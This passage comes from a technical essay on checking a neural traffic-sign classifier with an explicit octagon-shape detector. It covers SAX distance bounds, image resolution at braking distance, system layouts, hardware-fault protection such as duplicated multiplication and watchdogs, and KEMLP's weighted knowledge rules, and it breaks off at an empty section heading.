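Comparing only the averages drops the last term, which can't be negative, so the distance can't grow. In the second step, letters replace the averages. The function dist uses the smallest gap that two averages with those letters could have, so again the distance can't grow. The proof doesn't assume that the data follow a normal distribution, which matters because an octagon's distances don't.

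A large MINDIST proves that the measured outline differs from the stored octagon, but a small one doesn't prove that they match. With eight segments, the MINDIST between the octagon and the circle is zero, although the true distance between the octagon's normalised series and a flat line is 12.6.

This suits the veto rule. If the system rejects "stop" whenever MINDIST is above some limit, every outline it rejects also has a true distance above that limit, so a comparison of the full series would have rejected it too. Shortening the series to letters therefore cannot cause a missed stop that the full comparison would have avoided, though it can let through more false stops. The reverse rule lacks this protection because it relies on a small MINDIST.

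However, the proof covers only the two lists of numbers. When a branch crosses one corner of a stop sign, the shape check can correctly compute a large MINDIST and still be wrong to veto the classification.

This routine also probably does not need letters. SAX saves much work when a program searches millions of series, but a shape check compares one outline with one stored octagon. The full comparison takes 160 subtractions and squarings per shift, which is trivial for any processor. Lin and colleagues describe a general scheme in which a program finds an approximate answer and then confirms it on the original data. A designer could apply it here by using MINDIST to reject clear mismatches and the full distance to confirm an octagon.

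Shortening the outline may also reduce accuracy. Wei and colleagues got 88.57% of fish shapes right using full outlines, and compared this with the 64% from an earlier project that had reduced each outline to 40 points. The two methods also measured similarity differently, so the missing points may not explain the whole gap. Wei and colleagues nevertheless decided to keep the full series.

### A stop sign at 46 metres

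The following example is illustrative. Take a stop sign 0.75 metres wide and a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, which means that an object one metre wide and one metre away would span 1,500 pixels. As before, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to brake comfortably at 3 metres per second squared. One second of reaction time adds 14 metres, so the car has to recognise the sign at about 46 metres. At that distance, the width of the sign in the image is

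$$\frac{1500\times0.75}{46}\approx 24\text{ pixels}$$

The distance from the octagon's centre to the middle of a side is half its width, about 12.2 pixels, and the distance to a corner is 13.2 pixels, so the corners stand out by one pixel. The routine has to detect this difference even though rounding shifts the outline by up to half a pixel in places, and blur from movement or the lens can distort it further.

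The difference grows as the car approaches. At 15 metres, the corners stand out by about three pixels, but that is much too late for comfortable braking. With a longer focal length of 4,500 pixels, the corners would stand out by three pixels at 46 metres, but the camera would cover a much smaller part of the scene unless it had a larger sensor with more pixels.

Signs rarely face the camera exactly. If a sign is turned by 20° about its post, its width in the image shrinks to cos 20°, or 94%, of its original value, while its height stays the same. This 6% change is nearly as large as the 7.6% difference that distinguishes the octagon from a circle. If $R$ keeps its original value, the middles of the left and right sides are now $0.87R$ from the centre, and the middles of the top and bottom sides are still at $0.92R$. Four of the corners are at $0.95R$ and the other four at $0.99R$. The eight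 peaks are no longer equal and now sit on two broad waves, which changes the SAX word. A turned circle also shows the two waves, so its series is no longer flat.

The routine could correct for this by stretching the outline until its width and height are equal, or by storing separate series for several viewing angles. Stretching seems simpler, but it relies on measuring the width and height accurately. On a sign 24 pixels wide, an error of one pixel is 4% of the width.

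Doran and Veljanovska use the network AlexNet because its input is relatively large, at 227 by 227 pixels, but they describe even this size as barely acceptable for finding edges deterministically. With the camera in the example, a stop sign would span 227 pixels only when it is about 5 metres away. Enlarging a 24-pixel sign to fill AlexNet's input doesn't restore the lost detail, because the rounding errors grow along with the corners.

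For a car at 50 km/h with this camera, "cannot tell" would therefore often be the right output at the distance where the decision to brake has to begin. If the routine had to choose between "octagon" and "no octagon" there, its output would often be a guess.

### Other explicit methods

Another approach is the Hough transform, in which edge pixels vote for the shapes they could belong to. For a circle of a given radius, each edge pixel votes for every point at that distance from it, and the votes from pixels on the same circle concentrate at its centre. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) used this method to find round signs in experiments on deceiving sign readers. Its program smooths the image and marks the edges with a Canny detector, which gives cleaner lines than a plain Sobel filter, then crops each circle it finds and passes it to a neural classifier. For straight-sided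 shapes, each edge pixel votes for the lines that could pass through it, and an octagon appears as eight lines at 45° intervals.

Voting doesn't need a closed outline. If a branch hides one corner, the visible parts of the sides still contribute votes, whereas a routine that follows the outline includes the edge of the branch in its measurements. But telling circles from octagons is as difficult with a circle detector as with the distance series. On the 24-pixel sign, every edge pixel of the octagon lies within one pixel of a circle, so the octagon's votes pile up at its centre, as a circle's do.

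Loy and Barnes (2004), in *Fast shape-based road sign detection for a driver assistance system*, designed a voting method for triangles, squares and octagons that uses their symmetry and the directions of their edges to locate their centres. The sides of an octagon face in only eight directions, 45° apart, while the edge of a circle faces in every direction. Near an octagon's corner, the direction of the side differs from that of a circle by up to 22.5°. In a small image, this difference may well be easier to measure than a one-pixel difference in distance, although blur rounds off the corners and mixes the edge directions there.

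Loy and Barnes report a detection rate of over 95% on still images. Leaning signs don't affect the method, and it runs fast enough for use in a car. The detection rate measures only how many of the signs present were found. To judge a veto rule, a designer would also need to know how often the method finds an octagon in a round sign. *Regular polygon detection* extends the idea to regular shapes in general, including indoor scenes, and tests its stability on noisy images.

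Polygon fitting replaces the outline with a few straight lines and counts the corners. A common version starts with two distant points on the outline and adds corners until no part of the outline is further from the lines than a set tolerance. With the wrong tolerance, this test mistakes a circle for an octagon. When the procedure divides a circle into eight equal arcs, the middle of each arc is 7.6% of the radius from its straight line. With four arcs, it is 29%. At any tolerance between these two values, the procedure finds eight corners on a circle. A tolerance of 2% of the perimeter is 12.6% of the radius, so a check with that setting would confirm a round speed-limit sign as an octagon. To separate the shapes, the tolerance has to be below 7.6% of the radius, which is about one pixel on the 24-pixel sign.

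Distance-to-border features do not require the sign's centroid. The program draws an upright rectangle around the sign and measures the distance from each point on the rectangle to the sign. For an octagon, this distance is zero along the middle 41% of each side of the rectangle and rises in a straight line towards the corners. For a circle, it rises in a curve. These measurements are quick and easy to inspect, but they change when the sign leans, because the rectangle stays upright. A designer could write a rule for them or use them to train a small classifier, but the classifier would bring back the dependence on training data that the shape check was meant to avoid.

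For a stop-sign check, edge directions seem the best starting point because they differ more between octagons and circles and can still be used when the outline has gaps. The centroid distance is simpler to explain and works well on large, clean outlines. A designer should compare the two on the same small images before choosing, since the published results come from different tasks.

### Running time and the missing error rate

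Doran and Veljanovska measured 1.942 seconds for a naive version of their SAX routine on a desktop computer with an Intel i9 processor. In that time, a car at 50 km/h covers 27 metres. If this delay replaces the one-second reaction time in the earlier example, the car has to start reading the sign at 59 metres instead of 46. At that distance, the sign is only 19 pixels wide and its corners stand out by about 0.8 pixels, so the delay also makes the octagon harder to recognise.

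The figure is probably due more to the program than to the method. Applying both Sobel patches to a 227-by-227 image takes under a million multiplications, and the comparison with the stored octagon takes a few thousand more steps. A compiled program on the same computer should finish in a small fraction of a second. Doran and Veljanovska present their timings as preliminary.

The lack of an error rate is more serious. Doran and Veljanovska show that the corners are visible in one image, but do not report how many GTSRB stop signs their routine recognises or how many round signs it mistakes for octagons. Veljanovska and Doran give no such figures in their 2025 paper either. Their example there is detecting anomalous shapes in industry, and they argue that such checks suit applications that depend less on context than driving does. A factory can often keep the camera position, the lighting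 and the distance to the object constant, which would remove most of the difficulties in the 46-metre example. For road use, the designer would have to measure both error rates at each image size, because a routine that works on a 200-pixel sign may be useless on a 24-pixel one.

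## Connecting the shape check to the neural network

After choosing a shape routine, a designer still has to decide where it gets its image and which processor runs it. These choices determine what can make the classifier and the shape check fail together, and how much of the calculation needs protection against hardware faults. Doran and Veljanovska describe one layout in which the shape check runs beside the whole network, and another in which both use the same first layer. Some sign readers use a third layout, in which a shape detector runs first and the network reads only what the detector finds.

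### Three layouts

In the parallel layout, the classifier and the shape check receive the same image. The classifier computes its 43 scores, the shape check traces the outline, and a small piece of logic then applies the veto rule. Because the two parts share only the image, they can run on different processors, and an engineer can retrain the network without changing the shape check.

In practice, the classifier and the shape check usually share the crop as well. GTSRB images are already cropped, but in a car, another program has to find the sign first. If that program cuts off one side of a stop sign, both the classifier and the shape check get an incomplete octagon. If it misses the sign, neither gets anything. Rezaei's check has this weakness because it examines the region the network marked. Giving the shape check a wider crop from the original camera pixels would help with badly placed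 crops but not with missed signs.

In the hybrid CNN, the shape check takes its edges from the network. The first layer of a CNN already slides filters across the image, and a Sobel filter is a filter with fixed weights. Doran and Veljanovska therefore turn one first-layer filter into a Sobel filter and compute it with protection against hardware faults. Its output goes both to the outline tracing and, with the other filters' outputs, to the network's next layer. They hoped to save computation this way, and thought the network might benefit from the edge data that the shape check uses.

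The drawback is that both parts now depend on the network's resized input, one shared filter, and the processor that runs the first layer. If that processor stalls, the car gets neither a classification nor a shape. A wrong output from the shared filter harms the shape check more than it harms the classifier, which also uses many other filters.

Sitawarin and colleagues used a serial layout for round signs, in which a circle detector finds the signs and a neural network classifies the crops. With an octagon detector in front, the network would process only objects that had already passed the shape check. This saves computing time because the network runs on a few small crops instead of the whole scene.

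A serial system, like the veto rule, reports a stop sign only when both parts agree. The two designs differ when the shape routine fails. In the parallel layout, the classifier still outputs "stop", and the car can slow down because the two parts disagree. In the serial layout, the classifier never receives the image, so no disagreement is detected and the car drives past the sign at full speed. If the shape routine also has to find the other signs, its failures affect those too.

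| Layout | What the two parts share | How they can fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | The camera image and usually the crop | A bad crop spoils both results |
| Hybrid | Also the resized image, one filter and the processor for the first layer | A stalled processor leaves the car with no result |
| Serial | The image, and the crop that the shape detector produces | If the detector misses the sign, the network never sees it |

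### The single protected channel

Systems that have to be reliable often need data from unreliable sources, a problem engineers faced long before they used neural networks. The safest solution is to build the whole path from sensor to actuator twice, which is expensive. Armoush (2010), in *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, describes a cheaper solution, the protected single channel, which keeps one path and adds checks along it. The simpler version checks only the incoming data, for example by testing whether a value lies in a possible range or matches its checksum. The fuller version also measures what the actuator did and compares this with the command.

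In *An Early-Stage Workflow Proposal for the Generation of Safe and Dependable AI*, Doran and Veljanovska adapt this pattern to a CNN. They treat the network like an unreliable sensor and pass its answer through a validator, which is the shape check. Dependability then rests on the validator, so the software that trains the network does not need safety approval.

*Dependability Patterns* (Buckley and Fernandez, 2023) describes a related pattern called the trusted base. The designer arranges the system so that its most critical requirements depend on only a small part of it, and then has to make only that part reliable. With the shape check as the trusted base, the system can meet the requirement "never report a stop sign without an octagon" however badly the network performs. It cannot meet the requirement "report every stop sign" this way, because that also depends on the network.

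Armoush also estimates how much the protected channel improves a system. Let $f$ be the probability that the unprotected channel fails, $P$ the share of faults that are transient (they disappear by themselves), and $C$ the share of those that the checks discover. The new probability of failure is

$$f_{\text{new}}=(1-CP)\,f$$

If 80% of faults are transient and the checks discover 90% of them, the pattern removes 72% of failures. The formula counts every discovered fault as an avoided failure, which is reasonable if the system can take another reading a moment later and get the right value. It doesn't fit a veto, because rejecting a wrong "stop" doesn't identify the sign, and rejecting a correct one creates a new failure.

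The pattern also cannot handle persistent faults. For this reason, Armoush considers it unsuitable on its own for systems with special safety requirements, and recommends combining it with an immediate safe state if one exists. A car travelling at 50 km/h has no such state. Most of a classifier's errors are persistent, since the network misreads the same image in the same way every time. If the shape check catches such an error, it does so because it uses a different method from the network. The pattern's performance on transient faults is weak evidence of how often this will happen.

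### Replacing a filter in AlexNet

Doran and Veljanovska trained AlexNet on GTSRB to find out whether a network stays accurate with a Sobel filter in its first layer. AlexNet takes a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, and its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in all three colour channels. They replaced the first filter with Sobel patches, using the left-right patch for the first and third channels and the top-bottom patch for the second. The network's accuracy did not change substantially. Veljanovska and Doran later added that the confusion matrices, which show how often the network mistakes each class for each of the others, differed slightly.

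They then replaced each of the 96 filters in turn and plotted the network's confidence in the class "stop". Confidence varied substantially depending on which filter was replaced, so some filters evidently matter much more for stop signs than others.

Overall accuracy could easily hide such an effect. The GTSRB test set averages about 294 images per class. If the network began to misclassify a tenth of the images in a class of that size, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.23 percentage points. A designer should therefore choose which filter to replace by measuring the effect on stop signs specifically.

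In another experiment, Doran and Veljanovska put the Sobel filter in place before training and tried to keep it constant. Their software, TensorFlow, can in theory freeze a filter, but the filter's values still changed slightly after every batch of images or every pass through the data, so the researchers had to reset the values each time. The accuracy was the same as when they replaced the filter after training. The fixed filter did no harm, but they could not tell whether the network had learned anything useful from it.

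Even a small drift in the Sobel weights matters, because the shape check's main advantage is that it follows a known rule. If the weights change during training, the edge threshold an engineer chose for the original filter may no longer be right. It would be safer to store the Sobel weights as a constant outside the trained layer and join the filter's output to that of the other 95 filters.

Two features of AlexNet's first layer also make it awkward for recognising shapes, and Doran and Veljanovska discuss neither. One is that the filters move four pixels at a time, so each produces a grid of only 55 by 55 values. If a stop sign fills the 227-pixel-wide input, its corners are about 9 pixels farther from its centre than the middles of its sides are, which is only 2.3 points on the grid.

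The other is that a CNN filter normally adds up the results from its three colour channels. At the boundary between a stop sign's white border and its red face, the red channel hardly changes, because white contains about as much red as the face does. The green and blue channels both change sharply. The sum is therefore roughly the top-bottom result from green plus the left-right result from blue:

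$$g_{\text{filter}}\approx g_y+g_x$$

On the sloping side at the upper right, green and blue get brighter towards the right and darker towards the bottom. The left-right and top-bottom results therefore have the same size and opposite signs, and they cancel when added. The same happens at the lower left, so two of the octagon's eight sides vanish from the edge image. The usual formula for edge strength avoids this by squaring the two results before adding them. To use it, the shape check needs the two results separately, either from two first-layer filters or taken before the filter adds its colour channels.

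The experiment covers only AlexNet, an old network from 2012. AlexNet has so many large first-layer filters that losing one probably has little effect. The small network described at the start has only 16 first-layer filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, so one filter is a much larger share of what it can detect. Two training runs of the same network can also produce slightly different confusion matrices by chance, so a designer would have to train the chosen network several times with and without the filter to measure its effect.

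### Multiplying twice and counting the errors

A Sobel filter gives the right edges only if the processor multiplies correctly. Doran and Veljanovska therefore perform each multiplication twice and compare the products. Their routine returns the product and a marker that is true if the two results agree. The program that runs the filter assumes that each operation has failed unless the marker is true.

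If the products differ, the program repeats the multiplication and adds a fixed amount to an error counter. After each success, it subtracts one from the counter, which never falls below zero. If the counter reaches a ceiling, the program stops and reports a failure. Engineers call this a leaky bucket, because errors fill the counter and successes slowly drain it. In a version described by Buckley and Fernandez, the counter instead starts at a set value, loses a point for each fault and recovers over time. When it reaches its limit, the system takes the faulty unit out of service.

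The following trace uses an increment of 5 and a ceiling of 10, both chosen for illustration. The counter starts at zero.

| Multiplication | First product | Second product | Counter afterwards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 60 | 120 | 120 | 0 | Accept |
| 1 × 220 | 220 | 92 | 5 | Repeat |
| 1 × 220 again | 220 | 220 | 4 | Accept |
| Four more, all correct | – | – | 0 | Accept |
| 2 × 200 | 400 | 144 | 5 | Repeat |
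| 2 × 200 again | 400 | 144 | 10 | Stop |

In the second row, a flipped bit worth 128 turns 220 into 92. The fault is gone by the next attempt, and after five correct multiplications the counter is back at zero. In the last two rows, a bit worth 256 fails twice in succession and the program stops. Doran and Veljanovska intend a run of correct operations to cancel one error but not two successive ones.

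Repeating a single multiplication takes almost no time, whereas a system that compared results only at the end of the network would have to rerun the whole network after one mismatch. The ceiling also limits the number of repeats. Doran and Veljanovska point out that systems which return to a saved state after an error have few ways to stop retrying if the error keeps recurring.

The increment determines how long an error affects the counter. With an increment of 5, a processor that got every tenth multiplication wrong would never reach the ceiling, because the counter would return to zero before the next error. Repeating the multiplications would still give correct products, but nobody would learn that the processor was failing. With an increment of 100,000 and a ceiling of 150,000, the program would stop if a second error came within 50,000 multiplications of the first.

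When the program stops, the shape check has no result for that image and should return "cannot tell", because a faulty multiplier is no evidence about the sign's shape. Under the strict veto rule, which rejects "stop" whenever the shape check fails to find an octagon, a hardware fault in the check will make the car miss a stop sign that the network has read correctly.

### What the comparison misses

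Comparing two products works well against a brief fault that affects only one of them, but a permanent fault can give the same wrong product twice. For example, if the bit worth 128 is stuck at zero in the multiplier, 1 × 220 gives 92 both times, so the products agree and the counter goes down.

Doing the second multiplication on a different multiplier would reveal this fault. If there is only one multiplier, the program can vary the calculation, for example by doubling one factor and halving the result. The second multiplication is then 2 × 220 = 440, which the stuck bit turns into 312. Half of that is 156, which does not match 92.

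The comparison also does not detect a Sobel weight changed by a memory fault, because both multiplications read the same value. Memory with error-correcting codes protects against this by storing extra bits to detect and repair such changes. Doran and Veljanovska report that makers of graphics processors have begun to include it, although they do not always publish details of their safety features. A program can also verify a checksum of the filter's weights before each image, which takes very little time.

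The steps after the filter need protection too. The shape check then traces the outline, measures the distances and compares them with the stored octagon, and the veto logic reads the result. A bit flip in the last step can turn "no octagon" into "octagon" even if every multiplication in the filter was verified.

None of this protection helps when the processor runs the shape check correctly but the check gives a wrong answer, such as "no octagon" for a stop sign with a branch across one corner.

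### Why one filter is enough

Doran and Veljanovska timed the whole first layer of AlexNet on a desktop computer. A Python program took 301.91 seconds with single multiplications and 648.87 seconds with double multiplications. TensorFlow's own code took 0.05 seconds without protection.

The protection therefore made the Python program 2.15 times slower, about the slowdown expected from a second multiplication and a comparison. The unprotected Python program was already 6,000 times slower than TensorFlow, because it handled the multiplications one by one while TensorFlow runs compiled code that does many at once. Doran and Veljanovska expect far shorter times on their target hardware, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose circuits a designer can configure.

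These timings cover all 96 filters, but the shape check uses only one. A filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and stops at 55 × 55 positions, so the number of multiplications is

$$55\times55\times363=1{,}098{,}075$$

The whole layer needs about 105 million multiplications, 96 times as many as one filter. In Python, one protected filter would take about 6.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 94 metres. At TensorFlow's speed, the same filter would take about a thousandth of a second, even after doubling. That estimate is optimistic, since comparing every product would disrupt the parallel calculation that makes TensorFlow fast.

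The design protects only one filter because the veto depends on the shape check alone. If a fault in one of the other 95 filters makes the network output "stop" for a speed-limit sign, the shape check finds a circle and rejects the answer, just as it would if poor training had caused the mistake. To prevent false stops of this kind, the designer does not have to protect the other 104 million multiplications in the layer or any of the later layers.

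This argument does not apply to missed stops. If a hardware fault makes the network classify a stop sign as "no entry", only the reverse rule can help.

Sharing a filter with the network saves little computation beyond what is saved by protecting only one filter. A separate shape check could apply both Sobel patches to a grey version of the full image. Each patch has six nonzero weights, so this takes 225 × 225 × 12 = 607,500 multiplications, plus about 155,000 to convert the image to grey. Doing both steps twice brings the total to about 1.5 million. In the hybrid CNN, the network has to compute the filter once anyway, so the check adds only one more copy, or 1.1 million multiplications. This is 0.4 million fewer than the separate check needs, a saving of less than half a percent of the layer's work.

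The hybrid saves only a little, and it gives the shape check a coarser outline and makes it depend on the network's processor. The parallel layout therefore seems better for a stop sign. Doran and Veljanovska suggest investigating whether later layers could also contribute to the check. That might save more, but later layers work with learned patterns, so a check that relied on them would lose much of its independence from training.

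### Other ways to catch hardware faults

A lockstep processor has two or more cores that execute the same instructions within a couple of clock cycles of each other. A circuit compares the cores' outputs and raises an error if they differ. Carmakers already use such processors in anti-lock brakes. Because the cores are physically separate, a stuck bit in one core shows up as a difference. The comparison covers every instruction, including those that trace the outline.

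Doran and Veljanovska's objection to resetting after a single error is strongest for an AI chip with 128 processing elements, where one faulty element would shut down everything. The objection is weaker for a separate shape check, which is small enough to run on an ordinary lockstep processor. The shape check would miss a few frames during a quick reset, but the classifier would keep running.

Running a whole network in lockstep is harder. In *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues ran an object-detection network on two Jetson TX1 boards, small computers with graphics processors, using 500 images 100 times each. The boards differed in their delays and patterns of running times, and the team could not explain why. A circuit comparing the boards' answers would have to wait for the slower one. The team thinks an FPGA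 is better suited, since two copies of the network could receive their data at the same moment and run at the same clock rate.

With triple redundancy, the system does each calculation three times and a voter picks the majority result. One wrong result doesn't interrupt the work, so the running time stays constant, whereas a system that does each calculation twice has to stop and repeat it when the results differ. But such repeats are rare, while triple redundancy always requires the third calculation. Buckley and Fernandez note that the whole system fails if the voter does, and describe a version with three voters. For a single filter, a third copy would add another 1.1 million multiplications, which is a manageable amount.

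Range limits require no repetition. The system checks whether a result lies between a lower and an upper limit, and raises an error or replaces the result with the nearest limit if it doesn't. This takes less computation than repetition, but Doran and Veljanovska point out that the system has to load limits on every operation from memory along with the weights and data. For a Sobel filter, the limits follow from the weights. With brightness values up to 255, the left-right patch can't give more than 4 × 255 = 1,020, so a result of 5,000 must be wrong.

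Smaller errors can pass the limit check. In the earlier example, the edge between a white border and dark trees had a strength of 640, and the threshold for an edge was 200. If the bit worth 512 flips, the strength becomes 128. This is well within the limits, so the system raises no error, but it is below the threshold, so the edge point disappears from the outline. Double multiplication would catch this fault if it affected only one of the products.

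Selective protection repeats only part of the network's work. *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* proposes choosing the parts where a fault does the most damage, because complete redundancy is often too demanding for small devices. Doran and Veljanovska cite an earlier analysis which found that protecting part of a network cannot guarantee reliable execution, and that the benefit depends heavily on the network. Their design avoids this problem by protecting the part that the veto rule needs, regardless of how sensitive the network is to faults there. The "reliability guarantee" in their paper's title therefore applies to the arithmetic of that part, and the classifier remains unprotected.

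### Control faults in accelerators

All these methods except lockstep focus on errors in computed values. An AI accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks, also contains control circuits that select which data to fetch and which step to run next. According to *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025), experiments with deliberately injected faults have shown that the registers that control the order of operations are especially vulnerable to bit flips.

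*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) studies hangs and crashes in an accelerator at Belle II, a particle-physics experiment. It cites a survey by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, who found that most studies look for silently corrupted results and neglect hangs, crashes and deadlocks. They also warn that injecting faults only in software cannot reveal some of these failures. A designer who tests the double multiplication by altering products in a Python program would therefore miss those failures.

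Double multiplication offers little protection against control faults. If a fault makes the program skip 20 rows of the image, every multiplication it performs is still correct. If the shape check hangs, its last answer may stay in memory. That answer might be "octagon", from a real stop sign a minute earlier. If the classifier then mistakes a petrol-station board for a stop sign, the veto logic could read the old answer, and the car would brake.

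As a simple precaution, the designer can attach the frame number to every result and discard any result that is late or belongs to another frame. The designer can also add a watchdog, a separate timer that reacts when the processor stops sending regular signals. Armoush describes a stricter version that Bosch proposed for controlling a vehicle's engine power. The watchdog sends a randomly chosen query, and the main processor has to run particular tests to produce the correct reply. If the reply is wrong, the watchdog shuts the system down.

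The same idea would work for the shape check. Between camera frames, a test program could send it a stored picture of an octagon or a circle and compare the result with the known shape. This would reveal hangs, and probably many of the permanent faults that double multiplication misses. If a test fails, the system should disable the shape check but keep the classifier running, since shutting down both would leave the car unable to recognize any signs.

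*In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* proposes adding circuits to the accelerator to detect control faults inside it. The circuits track the accelerator's sequence of states and raise an error if it departs from the permitted order. They need very little extra hardware and raise no errors while the accelerator is working properly.

Protecting the whole accelerator still reduces its power efficiency. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), which examines a common type of 8-bit accelerator, notes this effect for both redundant processors and protective software. It adds that engineers often don't understand well how a fault spreads through such a chip, which makes it hard to decide which parts can safely go unprotected.

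Some chips let the designer switch on protection only where it is needed. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an accelerator for satellites, describes an earlier system by Syed and colleagues that has several copies of the same hardware. In one mode, all the copies perform the same task to catch errors, and in another, they perform different tasks to save time. On a chip like this, a car could run the shape check, including its edge filter, in the protected mode and the classifier in the fast one. But fault rates measured on satellites or in particle physics would not apply to a car, because those systems are exposed to much more radiation.

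## Using shape as weighted evidence instead of a veto

A designer can treat a missing octagon as evidence against "stop" that stronger evidence can outweigh, rather than as a veto. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, KEMLP, built mainly to protect sign classifiers against manipulated images. It combines a main classifier with auxiliary detectors that each detect one feature, such as an octagonal border.

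### Permissive and preventive rules

In KEMLP, a rule links each detector to a class of sign. A permissive rule is an implication from feature to class, such as "if the border is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign." A preventive rule is the converse, "if the sign is a stop sign, its border is an octagon." The reverse rule and the veto rule rest on these same implications, but KEMLP gives each one a weight that sets how much a violation counts.

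The system combines the rules in a factor graph, a model that links each detector's output to the final answer through a small function called a factor. For a proposed answer, the factor is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. The system adds up the weights of the rules that hold and turns the totals into probabilities:

$$P(o\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(b_o+w_*\mathbf 1\{o=s_*\}+\sum_i w_i\mathbf 1\{s_i\Rightarrow o\}+\sum_j w_j\mathbf 1\{o\Rightarrow s_j\}\Big)$$

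Here $o$ is the proposed answer, 1 for "stop" and 0 for anything else. The classifier's answer is $s_*$, the permissive detectors' outputs are $s_i$, and the preventive detectors' outputs are $s_j$. The constant $b_o$ allows for how common stop signs are. Subtracting the total for "not stop" from the total for "stop" gives a simple score:

$$\Delta=b+w_*(2s_*-1)+\sum_i w_i s_i-\sum_j w_j(1-s_j)$$

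The classifier adds its weight to the score $\Delta$ if it outputs "stop" and subtracts it otherwise. A permissive detector adds its weight when it finds its feature, and a preventive detector subtracts its weight when it doesn't. The probability of "stop" is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so the system reports a stop sign when $\Delta$ is above zero.

### An example with three detectors

Suppose the classifier has a weight of 2. An octagon detector has a preventive rule with a weight of 3, a red-face detector has a preventive rule with a weight of 2, and a detector for the word "STOP" has a permissive rule with a weight of 2.5. These weights are invented, and $b$ is zero to simplify the arithmetic.

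| Object | Classifier | Octagon | Red face | Word "STOP" | Score | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with a branch across one corner | "Stop": +2 | Not found: −3 | Found: 0 | Found: +2.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Clear stop sign, misread as "no entry" | Not "stop": −2 | Found: 0 | Found: 0 | Found: +2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Red petrol-station board | "Stop": +2 | Not found: −3 | Found: 0 | Not found: 0 | −1 | 27% |
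| Triangular advance warning of a stop sign | "Stop": +2 | Not found: −3 | Not found: −2 | Found: +2.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

The weighted rule reports both stop signs and rejects the other two objects. The veto rule would miss both stop signs.

The last row shows that this success depends on the red-face detector being right. If the detector mistakes the warning sign's red border for a red face, the four outputs are the same as for the sign behind the branch, so the score is again 1.5 and the car stops 100 metres too early. Any rule that uses only these four outputs has to accept both objects or reject both, and the veto rule rejects both.

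A weighted rule can also reproduce the veto. The classifier and the word detector can together add at most 4.5, so if the octagon detector's weight is above 4.5, they cannot outweigh a missing octagon.

### Where the weights come from

The right weight depends on two error rates. For the octagon detector under a preventive rule, the truth rate $\alpha$ is the share of other signs on which it correctly finds no octagon. The false rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of stop signs on which it misses the octagon. For a permissive detector, $\alpha$ is the share of stop signs on which it finds the feature, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of other signs on which it does. If the detectors make independent errors and these rates are fixed, the best weight is

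$$w=\ln\frac{\alpha\,(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

An octagon detector with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$ has a weight of 3.0, as in the example. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the weight grows without limit. A veto therefore makes sense for a detector that almost never misses the octagon on a real stop sign, but much less for one that misses three in ten.

A detector's truth rate and false rate can differ between clean and manipulated images. Gürel and colleagues prove that the best weight is at least the value this formula gives with the lower of the two truth rates and the higher of the two false rates. A detector that stays accurate under attack therefore keeps a large weight.

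They fit the weights to labelled images, choosing the values that make the correct answers most probable. Their main classifier was almost perfect on clean images, so fitting on those alone gave it so much weight that the rules had no effect. To prevent this, they randomly flipped the classifier's answer in a share of the training examples. They tried shares from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and reported the best results, using 80% for some experiments and 20% or 40% for others.

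This share is the designer's guess at how often the classifier will be under attack. Like a softmax score, a probability of 82% from such a system is therefore not a measured frequency. The published accuracies are probably also somewhat optimistic, because they use the best share for each kind of attack, and on the road the kind of attack isn't known in advance.

### The accuracy bound

Gürel and colleagues measure success by the average accuracy over attacked images, marked $a$, and benign ones, marked $b$. Each kind counts according to its share $\pi$:

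$$A=\pi_a P_a(\text{correct})+\pi_b P_b(\text{correct})$$

They prove that, if the detectors help on average,

$$A\ge 1-\mathbb E\big[e^{-2\mu^2/v^2}\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is a guaranteed minimum for the correct answer's average lead over the wrong one, and $v^2$ measures how much the classifier and detectors can change that lead. The expectation averages over the classes and both clean and attacked images. Adding good detectors raises $\mu^2$ faster than $v^2$, so the guaranteed accuracy approaches 100%.

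They also work out a simple case in which the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. There are $n$ permissive and $n$ preventive detectors, all with the same two rates. The published bound is $1-\exp(-2n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2)$, but the exponent appears to be twice as large as it should be. The proof allows for the variation of $n$ detectors, although there are $2n$. With that corrected, the bound is

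$$A\ge 1-\exp\!\big(-n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, five detectors of each kind guarantee 83%, not the 97% that the published formula gives. One of each guarantees only 30%, which is worse than tossing a coin, so the bound doesn't help a designer who wants to add a single shape check.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the whole pipeline is certain to beat the main classifier alone:

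$$\gamma_D=\frac{1}{n+1}\min\Big\{\alpha_{*,D}-\tfrac12+\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,D}-\sum_{k'}\varepsilon_{k',D}\Big\}>\sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1}\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha_*}}$$

The left side is roughly the average lead that each detector contributes. If the sign is a stop sign, the permissive detectors supply the truth rates $\alpha_k$ and the preventive ones supply the false rates $\varepsilon_{k'}$. If it is another sign, they swap roles, and the minimum takes the worse of the two cases. The condition has to hold whether $D$ stands for clean images or attacked ones. The right side falls as the designer adds detectors and rises with the main classifier's accuracy $\alpha_*$, because a good classifier is harder to improve.

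For a classifier that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of image, it would take 51 detectors of each kind, with the rates above, to meet the condition. A tighter version in the proof lowers this to 41. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a few detectors may still help, but that has to be tested by experiment.

### When detectors fail together

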